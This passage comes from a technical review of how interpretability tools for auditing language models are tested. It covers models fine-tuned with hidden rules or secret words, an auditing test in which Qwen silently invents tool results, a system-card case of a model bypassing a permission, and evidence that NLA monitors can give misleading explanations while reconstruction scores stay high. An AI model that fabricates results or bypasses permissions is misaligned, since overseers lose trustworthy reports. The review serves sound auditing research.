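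| The model's own reasons, by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE latents, chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient methods measure how sensitive the choice between yes and no is to each field. They were the only interpretability methods that consistently beat the baseline, by about three to six points. When the models gave faithful reasons, asking for them worked best, but when the reasons were false, it was worse than having no extra information.

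Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. For models that gave no reasons, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict decisions, an investigator also needs the exact thresholds, which gradients don't supply. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage in accuracy grew to about ten points for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

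A simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. Without access to the models' internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to RelP in the last. The program was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Still, a better guess about the form of the rule raised accuracy nearly as much as access to the model's internals did.

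### What a model represents and what it does

To find out why most methods failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each method gave the fields. They used 80 of the car-buying models and the five fields with only two possible values, such as colour. They calculated how much of the variation in each method's scores they could explain by which field was being scored. They then added the field's value as a second factor, and whether the field was part of the model's rule as a third. Each column below gives the additional share of the variation that each factor explains.

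| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave fields similar scores whether or not they affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between representing the task and computing the decision. A model given a sentence about a red car has to represent the colour to process the sentence, even if its rule depends only on price. The label "colour of the car" would then describe the activation accurately but wouldn't explain the decision. Showing that colour explains a decision requires evidence that it affected the outcome.

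This result doesn't rule out SAEs or circuit tracing in general, because both used components trained for the original Gemma rather than the fine-tuned copies. The benchmark also suits gradients, because every relevant fact has its own labelled place in the input. A rule that depended on tone or the user's intentions would be harder to assign to particular words.

The fine-tuning may also have made some methods perform worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's released models had lost some of their general ability, with chat quality down to 86% of the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules, using a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. A tester should therefore check that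 a planted model both follows its rule and can still hold a normal conversation.

Szablewski and colleagues found that a tool's results depend on how the model was trained, even when the behaviour is equally strong. They planted each quirk in seven ways, and the success of activation oracles and other tools varied widely between versions. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect. A score from models trained in only one way may therefore reflect the training as much as the tool, even if the planted behaviours resemble natural ones.

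### Auditing tests for free-text explanations

Pando doesn't include NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests them on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using several tasks that resemble an auditor's work.

Twenty versions of Qwen are each trained to keep a different word secret. For each version, a judge reads one NLA explanation, taken from the start of the model's reply, and makes three guesses at the secret word.

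**Latent knowledge.** Qwen reads blog posts, old books and essays by learners and native speakers of English. The judge uses the NLA's explanations to estimate the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's first language. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that gave away the answer. They then asked Qwen for the answer in 32 different ways to check that it couldn't easily report it. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the original text.

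**Hint influence.** Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. To find out whether this last hint misled Qwen, the researchers remove the mark and ask again. They count the hint as the cause of the error if Qwen answers correctly, but not if it gives the same wrong answer. The judge has to tell the two cases apart from an NLA explanation of the activation at the last mark. There are 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and Qwen is wrong in all of them, so the judge can't succeed just by spotting errors.

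In the **silent fabrication** test, Qwen has to look up a fact with a tool that doesn't work. The researchers keep the cases where it reliably invents an answer and doesn't admit it. The judge then checks whether the NLA's explanations describe the answer as made up, with a phrase like "mock license records". The same procedure raised a false alarm in about 1% of cases without fabrication.

The latent knowledge test shows that the strength of a black-box baseline depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at inferring all three facts from the text alone. An NLA that reveals something Qwen can't report may therefore add little for an auditor who can give the same text to Opus.

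The tests also differed in where the useful evidence appeared. NLA explanations mentioned the secret word mostly for tokens at the start of the reply, so averaging activations over more tokens made the word harder to find. Evidence of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until it included text outside that passage. Averaging activations to save money could therefore make a dashboard better at one task and worse at the other.

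Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of NLA training. After that, scores for detecting secret words kept improving for most of the 500 rounds, while scores for hint influence and bloggers' ages stayed flat. Scores fell for identifying the period of a book and for mentioning a plausible method of solving a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the scores fell because training rewards reconstruction, which an NLA can achieve either by copying the input text or by describing the model's reasoning. As training continues, details that help reconstruction may replace details that help auditors. A team that chooses its NLA by reconstruction alone could therefore pick a version that is worse for some audits.

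The scores may instead be flat because the activations contain little of the information. For hint influence, the judge needs information about what Qwen would have done without the hint, which an activation may not contain.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

How a model behaves when its prompt is changed can provide ground truth even when nobody has trained a rule or secret into it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test explanations of mistakes and oddities that models produce on their own. The system collects 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to see what makes it stop.

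In one case, Gemma 3 27B was wrong about the range of a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in only one of 30 responses.

The researchers used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the system had selected those edits as promising enough to test. A language model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either with or without an interpretability tool.

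The table shows AUROC scores for ranking true claims above false ones, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

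None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. Opus scored 0.808 with an NLA, but it did just as well by reading the transcript alone. Without this black-box baseline, Karvonen and colleagues' results would have made the NLA look useful. More tool calls, more activations and an overnight attempt to optimise the prompts made no difference.

The tools did change the predictors' answers, improving accuracy on some claims and reducing it on others. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had no effect, and fell from 73% to 63% on claims where it had one. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but explicitly connected the two for only three of 479 true claims.

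A description can mislead without being false. In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name was in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing it. xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Gemma may have represented the streamer's fame without using it, like the colour of the car in Pando.

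This test has three limitations. Predicting the result of an edited prompt is only a stand-in for questions that nobody can check directly, since anyone with access to the model can run the prompt. All three tools read activations, so the test doesn't cover the gradient methods that did best on Pando. The behaviours were mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, while auditors often look for more sophisticated behaviours, which may have clearer representations.

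Even so, the result matters for how companies use these tools. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent system card's statement that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This claim about the model's beliefs is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them. They also want system cards to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript, which most case studies don't do.

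Interpretability tools are often defended as a way to find hypotheses, which auditors can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could come up with such hypotheses without NLAs. They described four odd behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. When asked why Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian, Opus 4.1 gave faulty training data as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. Across all four behaviours, both models included the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, an auditor with three guesses could often have searched the training data for the fault without an NLA.

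## Scoring the labels attached to features

Planted rules and secrets test a dashboard on one known fact at a time, but a feature dashboard may show thousands of labels for latents that nobody planted. These labels can still be checked. A label such as "mentions of legal contracts" implies that the latent fires on text about contracts and not elsewhere, and anyone with access to the model and the SAE can look up where it fires. To score a label, researchers give it to a judge model, which predicts where the latent fires on text that the labelling model never saw. They then compare the predictions with the actual firings.

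This ground truth is exact, but it describes the latent, not the model's own features. Chen notes that even SAEs with random feature directions get label scores close to those of trained SAEs.

### Predicting where a latent fires

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, for neurons rather than latents. The judge reads the label and predicts a strength *p* for every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real strengths *a*:

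*r* = sum of (*p* − *p̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √(sum of (*p* − *p̄*)² × sum of (*a* − *ā*)²)

Here *p̄* and *ā* are averages over the tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose a latent fires on only the third of four tokens, with a strength of 8, and the judge predicts 5 for the second and third tokens and 0 for the others. The correlation is 0.58, even though the latent fires on only one of the two tokens the judge picked.

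Simulation gives high scores to labels that cover the strong firings, but it can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group whose scoring software Neuronpedia has adapted, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A judge with the label "the word *stop*" would predict firing on every "stop" and could still achieve a high correlation.

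The choice of test passages also affects the score. OpenAI's test sets mixed the passages that activated each neuron most strongly with random ones. Chen calculated that a predictor given only each neuron's average activation on each passage would score 0.288 on 400 of these neurons. GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels. A moderate score could therefore come from recognising the right passages without finding the right tokens.

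Detection and fuzzing are simpler and much cheaper than simulation. In detection, the judge sees whole passages with nothing marked and decides which ones activate the latent. EleutherAI's original version used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random non-activating ones. In fuzzing, which Neuronpedia uses, the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million latents on five passages each would cost $125 by either method with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

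*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) explains why it helps to use both fuzzing and detection. Suppose a latent fires on "to" only in the phrase "to date", and its label is "the word *to*". The label does well in fuzzing, because the marked token is "to" in the activating passages and usually something else in the others. It does badly in detection, because the judge accepts any passage that contains "to", and nearly every passage does.

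Detection and fuzzing are still the usual methods in 2026, but fuzzing has come under criticism. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) advises against relying on fuzzing alone. It found detection the most stable of four scores, though all four vary between runs. Chen found that Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small reveal the answers through the number of marked tokens, which averages 3.6 in non-activating excerpts and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the non-activating excerpts have, scores 0.969 without using the label. The language models that judged the same tests scored 0.838.

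This doesn't prove that the judges counted marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of excerpt had matching marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but one of the original judges scored almost the same as before. We can't tell from the score alone whether a judge used the label.

### Predicting what a latent does to the output

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues also used, tests a label against the model's output. The tester strengthens the latent while the model writes, and a judge checks whether the text contains more of what the label describes. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try several strengths and calculate

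score = (*R*(best) − *R*(off)) / (1 − *R*(off))

where *R* is the share of outputs that contain the concept. If legal contracts appear in 10% of outputs with the latent switched off and in 55% at the most effective strength, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. When no strength raises the share, the score is zero.

This method can give a high score to a correct label like "makes the model write about contracts", which a test of input text could wrongly reject. But it can give a different correct label a low score, because a latent may respond to contracts in the input without making the model write about them. Strengthening a latent too much produces gibberish, and taking the best score from several strengths makes a high score by chance more likely when there are few outputs.

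### Rare firings and false alarms

Detection and fuzzing tests contain far more firings than ordinary text does. Suppose a label picks out 95% of a latent's firings (its recall) and wrongly picks out 5% of the places where the latent is off (its false alarm rate). On a test set that is half active and half inactive, the judge is right 95% of the time. Now suppose the latent fires on one token in 1,000, and apply the same label to a million tokens:

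| | Latent fires | Latent is off |
|---|---|---|
| Label picks out the token | 950 | 49,950 |
| Label passes over the token | 50 | 949,050 |

The label picks out 50,900 tokens, but only 950 of them are real firings. Its precision is therefore 950 / 50,900, or 1.9%. In general, if the latent fires in a share *π* of places, and the label has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

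The Star Wars latent in GPT-2 small fires on about 26 tokens in 100,000, so a label for it with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of only 0.5%.

The problem is less severe when the judge picks out passages instead of tokens. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000 and its firings are independent, 12% of 128-token passages contain at least one. With 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, precision would be 72%. Real firings tend to cluster in the same passages, so the true precision is probably lower.

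Small tests can't show that a label's false alarm rate is low enough. A label with a 5% rate has a 36% chance of producing no false alarms on 20 non-activating passages (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 random passages with no false alarms.

Balanced accuracy, the formula Neuronpedia uses for fuzzing, also barely penalizes overly broad labels when the latent is rare. If a perfect label for the latent that fires 1,000 times in a million tokens is broadened to pick out another 1,000 tokens at random, precision drops from 100% to 50% and F1 from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

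Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring formulas on neurons and other units from image and language models. They doubled the size of a correct concept by adding random inputs, which should lower its score. F1 and correlation fell for more than 99% of units, but balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54%. Correlation also failed the test when half the inputs came from the unit's strongest firings, as in simulation scoring. It then fell for only 60% of units, so even a good formula needs representative test inputs.

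### Fifty labels checked by hand

In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's standard software for labelling and scoring. A good label had to account for most of the latent's firings, including weak ones, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output, and be short enough to read. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

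- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the latent was really about what the model would write next.
- Two were false. One said "short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unreadable. One used 89 words to list days and times when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

With only 50 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the criteria, and would be 32% if unreadable labels didn't count as failures.

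Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It could look at weak firings, write passages to try to disprove its label, and steer the model to see what the latent did. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels with Neuronpedia's tools. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for the 27 latents that had labels from all three sources. The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to the activating passages than to the non-activating ones, and it uses no judge.

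| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 latents, and the experts had the best label for one. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for a judge to apply. More than 98% of firings are weaker than the top examples and look much noisier, so an accurate label needs qualifications. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

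The experts' labels scored close to the others on the embedding score and fell far behind only when a language model had to apply them. This fits the idea that the judge had trouble applying the qualifications in those labels, although the embedding might not capture qualifications at all. The choice of judge may also matter, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and judged all the labels, and it may be better at applying labels written in its own style.

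It is also possible that some of the experts' labels were worse. If the latent often fires on "to date", a representative test should have given Delphi's label a lower score. Either the test included few of those firings or the expert overstated their importance, and the scores don't show which.

The agent's behaviour is better evidence that higher scores don't necessarily mean better labels. On one latent it rephrased its label 45 times, trying to gain two points, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed latents that affect the output, because the results didn't improve its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. A dashboard team that selects labels this way needs a separate test of whether the labels have become more accurate.

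### Bad labels and bad latents

A label can score badly because it is wrong or because the latent has no clear pattern to describe. Puri and colleagues use four measures to distinguish these cases. One is the intervention score given earlier, which they call faithfulness. The others concern where the latent fires:

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A model writes passages from the label, and the tester checks whether they activate the latent more than random text does | The label is too vague or wrong |
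| Responsiveness | A judge finds natural passages that contain the concept, and the tester checks whether they activate the latent more than other passages do | The latent doesn't reliably respond to the concept |
| Purity | The tester checks whether the strongest firings all come from passages that contain the concept | The latent also responds to something else |

One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Passages written from the label often used "belt" in other senses, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. A better label would fix this. Another latent had a label that described its main concept, but purity was low because the latent also fired for other reasons. A longer label might cover those too, so low purity doesn't always mean the latent is useless.

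Simulation scores can miss this problem. Puri and colleagues found that, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the sample as a whole.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, each with labels from three language models. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each assigned about 90 to 110 latents to a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest. By this method, 45 to 51% of latents were well explained, 43 to 46% had no coherent pattern, and 5 to 9% had a pattern that the labels missed. On these figures, better labels would fix fewer than one latent in ten, and most of the remaining failures would need a better SAE.

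The exact shares are doubtful, because the classifiers often disagreed with a more careful review of 233 latents. The share of bad latents could also be an overestimate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some latents with no apparent pattern may be explained by their effect on the output, and this seemed true of seven of the 50 latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked.

People were much better than automatic scores at recognising bad latents. In the careful review, the three researchers correctly identified 67 to 87% of the latents with no pattern, while a rule that used only automatic scores correctly identified 10% and passed 58% as well explained.

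Some faults appear only when someone compares two latents. One latent in the same SAE fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both labels were correct, but a user who relied on the first latent to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

### Near misses and matched pairs

Random passages rarely test the limits of a label. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a useful test is "the bus stop", which contains the word but shouldn't activate the latent. EleutherAI looked for such passages among those that activate latents with similar directions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead chose non-activating sentences that were similar to activating ones in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025). They found that these sentences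 were better at proving labels wrong, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad.

Near misses matter most for ambitious labels. A latent that seems to represent reasoning may only respond to words that people often use when they reason. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting tokens into text and having a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that accompany reasoning, and that researchers should try to falsify such labels before accepting them.

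A tester can avoid relying on a language model's judgment by using concepts that people have already annotated. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on image models. One of its datasets contains bird photographs annotated for details such as belly pattern. For each attribute, the researchers looked for up to three latents that together fired on the right photographs, and scored the match with F1.

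A latent can match an attribute by accident, for instance if birds with striped bellies usually appear in front of reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They removed failed edits with an automatic check and by hand. If an edit changes a solid belly to a striped one, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off:

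score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose in 100 pairs the "striped" latents switch on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of 0.35. The "solid" latents switch off 30 times and on 5 times, an average change of −0.25. The score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60, out of a maximum of 2.

Some matches with high F1 scores did poorly on this test. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, F1 kept rising until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries have more latents to choose from, which makes accidental matches more likely.

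Annotations cover only the attributes somebody thought to list, so a latent for an unlisted attribute gets no credit even if it is perfectly clear. Klotz and colleagues also tested the latents themselves rather than written labels, and they used only images. But a tester can apply the same idea to text, for example by changing "don't stop" to "please stop" and leaving the rest of the passage alone. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool for writing pairs of passages that differ in this way.

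### A scoring protocol

The following procedure combines these tests for a dashboard of SAE labels. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. **Draw the sample.** Choose 200 latents at random from the whole SAE, including any without labels. Record the source of the text, how you select passages, and the versions of the labelling model and the judge.
2. **Measure how often each latent fires.** Run the model on text that the labelling model never saw, and record the share of 64-token passages in which the latent fires. This is *π*.
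3. **Collect the passages.** For each latent, take 50 activating passages, with ten from each fifth of its firings by strength, 3,000 random non-activating ones and 50 near misses. Cut them at random points. In Neuronpedia's stored examples for GPT-2 small, Chen found the strongest firing on the middle token 91% of the time, which could give the answer away.
4. **Run detection.** Use a judge from a different family of models than the one that wrote the labels. Show it the label and the passages in random order, with nothing marked.
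5. **Calculate precision, recall and F1.** Use the random passages for the false alarm rate. Report errors on near misses separately, because near misses are much rarer in ordinary text. Read a sample of the false alarms to see whether the label or the judge was at fault.
6. **Swap the labels.** Repeat the test with labels from other latents. If the score hardly falls, the judge isn't using the labels. In a simulation test on random windows of text, Chen found that one judge's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after such a swap.
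7. **Test claims about the output.** If a label describes what the model will write, strengthen the latent and calculate the intervention score.
8. **Sort the failures by hand.** Have two people look for a pattern in the passages before they see the label. One of Kim and colleagues' researchers read a summary of the labels first and later reversed three judgments. If there is a pattern that the label misses, replace the label. If there is none in the input or the output, mark the latent as unexplained.

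At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, judging 3,000 passages would cost about eight cents per latent, or $15 for all 200. Suppose the judge accepts 45 of the 50 activating passages for one latent and three of the 3,000 random ones, and the latent fires in 1% of passages. Recall is 0.90, the false alarm rate is 0.001, and precision is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.90

With 30 false alarms instead of three, precision would fall to 0.48, while balanced accuracy would barely change, from 0.950 to 0.945.

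## Checking free-text explanations claim by claim

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description, usually several sentences long, for each activation. A description can be right about the subject of a text but wrong about the people in it, so researchers split each description into claims and judge them separately.

### From one explanation to a score

The procedure has five steps:

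1. **Save the text.** Keep the input up to the token that the activation came from. The activation can't depend on anything later.
2. **Split the explanation.** A language model breaks it into the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own.
3. **Sort the claims.** Some are about the text so far, and some predict what comes next. Others concern the writer's intentions or the model's state of mind, which nobody can check against the text.
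4. **Judge the claims about the text.** A judge marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had their judge quote the passage behind every verdict of "supported" or "contradicted", which lets a person check it quickly.
5. **Group the results by how specific the claims are.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues distinguish themes, named entities and details such as quotations.

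Bazzani and Mossing used much the same steps on 1,000 documents, with one explanation from a random position in each. One text they print announces a Korean-language event. Its closing lines mention Cornell gift cards for the winner and recognition for students who have completed three years of courses, then break off at "would like to raise awareness of". Here are nine claims from the NLA's explanation, judged against those lines:

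| Claim | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The text concerns the study of Korean | Theme | Supported |
| The setting is a university | Theme | Supported |
| The organisers hope to raise awareness | Detail | Supported |
| A student organisation at UC Berkeley is involved | Entity | Contradicted |
| The Korean club is at Loyola Chicago | Entity | Contradicted |
| The organisers hold Korean lunches | Detail | Unsupported |
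| They want to attract Korean students from China | Detail | Unsupported |
| A mention of Korean culture or language learning comes next | Prediction | Not about the text so far |
| The writer wants to promote Korea's global presence | Intention | Uncheckable |

Both themes and one of the three details are right, but neither entity is. The overall accuracy depends on which claims count. It is 3/5 (60%) if only the claims that the text settles count, 3/7 (43%) if unsupported claims count as false, and 3/9 (33%) if the prediction and the intention count as unsupported too. The explanation also quotes the text's last words as "the awareness of", which a lenient judge might accept and a strict one might mark as a misquotation.

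These choices make it hard to compare published figures. Lek and colleagues scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76 to 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. Their judge saw only the text before the activation, so correct predictions of the next words may have counted as unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing exclude predictions and uncheckable claims from their accuracy figure, so the same explanations would probably score better by their method.

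### What the training rewards

Such high error rates are less surprising given how an NLA is trained. Its verbaliser model turns an activation *h* into text, and its reconstructor model turns that text into a new activation *ĥ*. Both models first learn from descriptions that Claude wrote after reading ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards a small squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. In the released NLAs, both activations have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*h*, *ĥ*) and depends only on their directions.

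Researchers measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as they do for SAEs. If the average squared error is 0.15, and always guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Neither the reward nor the FVE compares the explanation with the input text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no score of this kind can reveal whether a reader will understand the explanations correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Rome" wherever it would have written "Paris" and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the names back before doing its work. Many explanations would now be false, but every reconstruction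 would be the same. In general, let *V* be the verbaliser, *R* the reconstructor and *σ* any reversible way of rewriting texts. Then

(*R* ∘ *σ*⁻¹) ∘ (*σ* ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

where ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. FVE depends only on the combined effect of the two models, so it is identical for both sides.

In practice, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's text close to what it wrote after the first stage, so it is unlikely to swap city names wholesale. But the penalty only keeps the text close to Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, whether or not those guesses are right.

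Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point on philosophical grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies one book without describing its contents.

### How often the claims are true

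To find out what NLAs get wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether they were correct, with occasional mistakes.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. Zhang and Turner, who trained their own NLAs in summer 2026, give Anthropic's rates as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which wasn't in the passage. This is the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so the explanation had the right subject but added a plausible source. If a passage did mention the annals, but by their English name, a judge comparing only the wording might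 reject a true claim.

To look for signs of which claims a reader can trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared for earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This may be partly because claims about themes are more likely both to recur and to be true, so a tester should check whether recurrence still predicts truth among claims of the same type.

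They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were too noisy in individual texts for a dashboard to use them to mark particular claims as true or false.

False claims stayed about as common throughout the training of Anthropic's NLAs, although training should replace them with true ones if true claims help reconstruction more. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's researchers had taken their flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly, and these later results weaken that argument.

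The explanations did become more informative. Lek and colleagues had a judge answer questions about a text from its explanation alone. They then gave the judge the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". The score compares the probability *p* that the judge gave the correct answer in each case:

score = ln(*p* with the right explanation / *p* with the other explanation)

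At the start of reinforcement learning, the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other explanation did, a difference of 0.6 to 1.1 in natural-log probability. Within a few hundred updates, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable, a difference of 1.2 to 2.4. An explanation can therefore help a reader answer questions about a text even when most of the explanation's claims are unsupported.

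### An NLA that started from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how good reconstruction can become when almost nothing in the explanations is true. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For the normal one, Claude read each training text and described what a model might be thinking about at that point. For the other, they asked Claude for implausible descriptions of the texts. They then trained both NLAs with the same reinforcement learning. At several stages, Claude Opus 4.8 split the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was plausible given the text.

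| | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's descriptions, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE of the NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The final FVEs differ by only 0.02, but the share of claims that were plausible was about eleven times as large for the normal NLA as for the implausible one. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the implausible NLA and made the normal one considerably worse.

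Training does remove some falsehoods. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every description Claude wrote. Within the first 100 of 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, the sentence disappeared from all the explanations. The sentence was the same for every text, so it could not help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. The false claims in the main experiment, which varied from text to text, survived.

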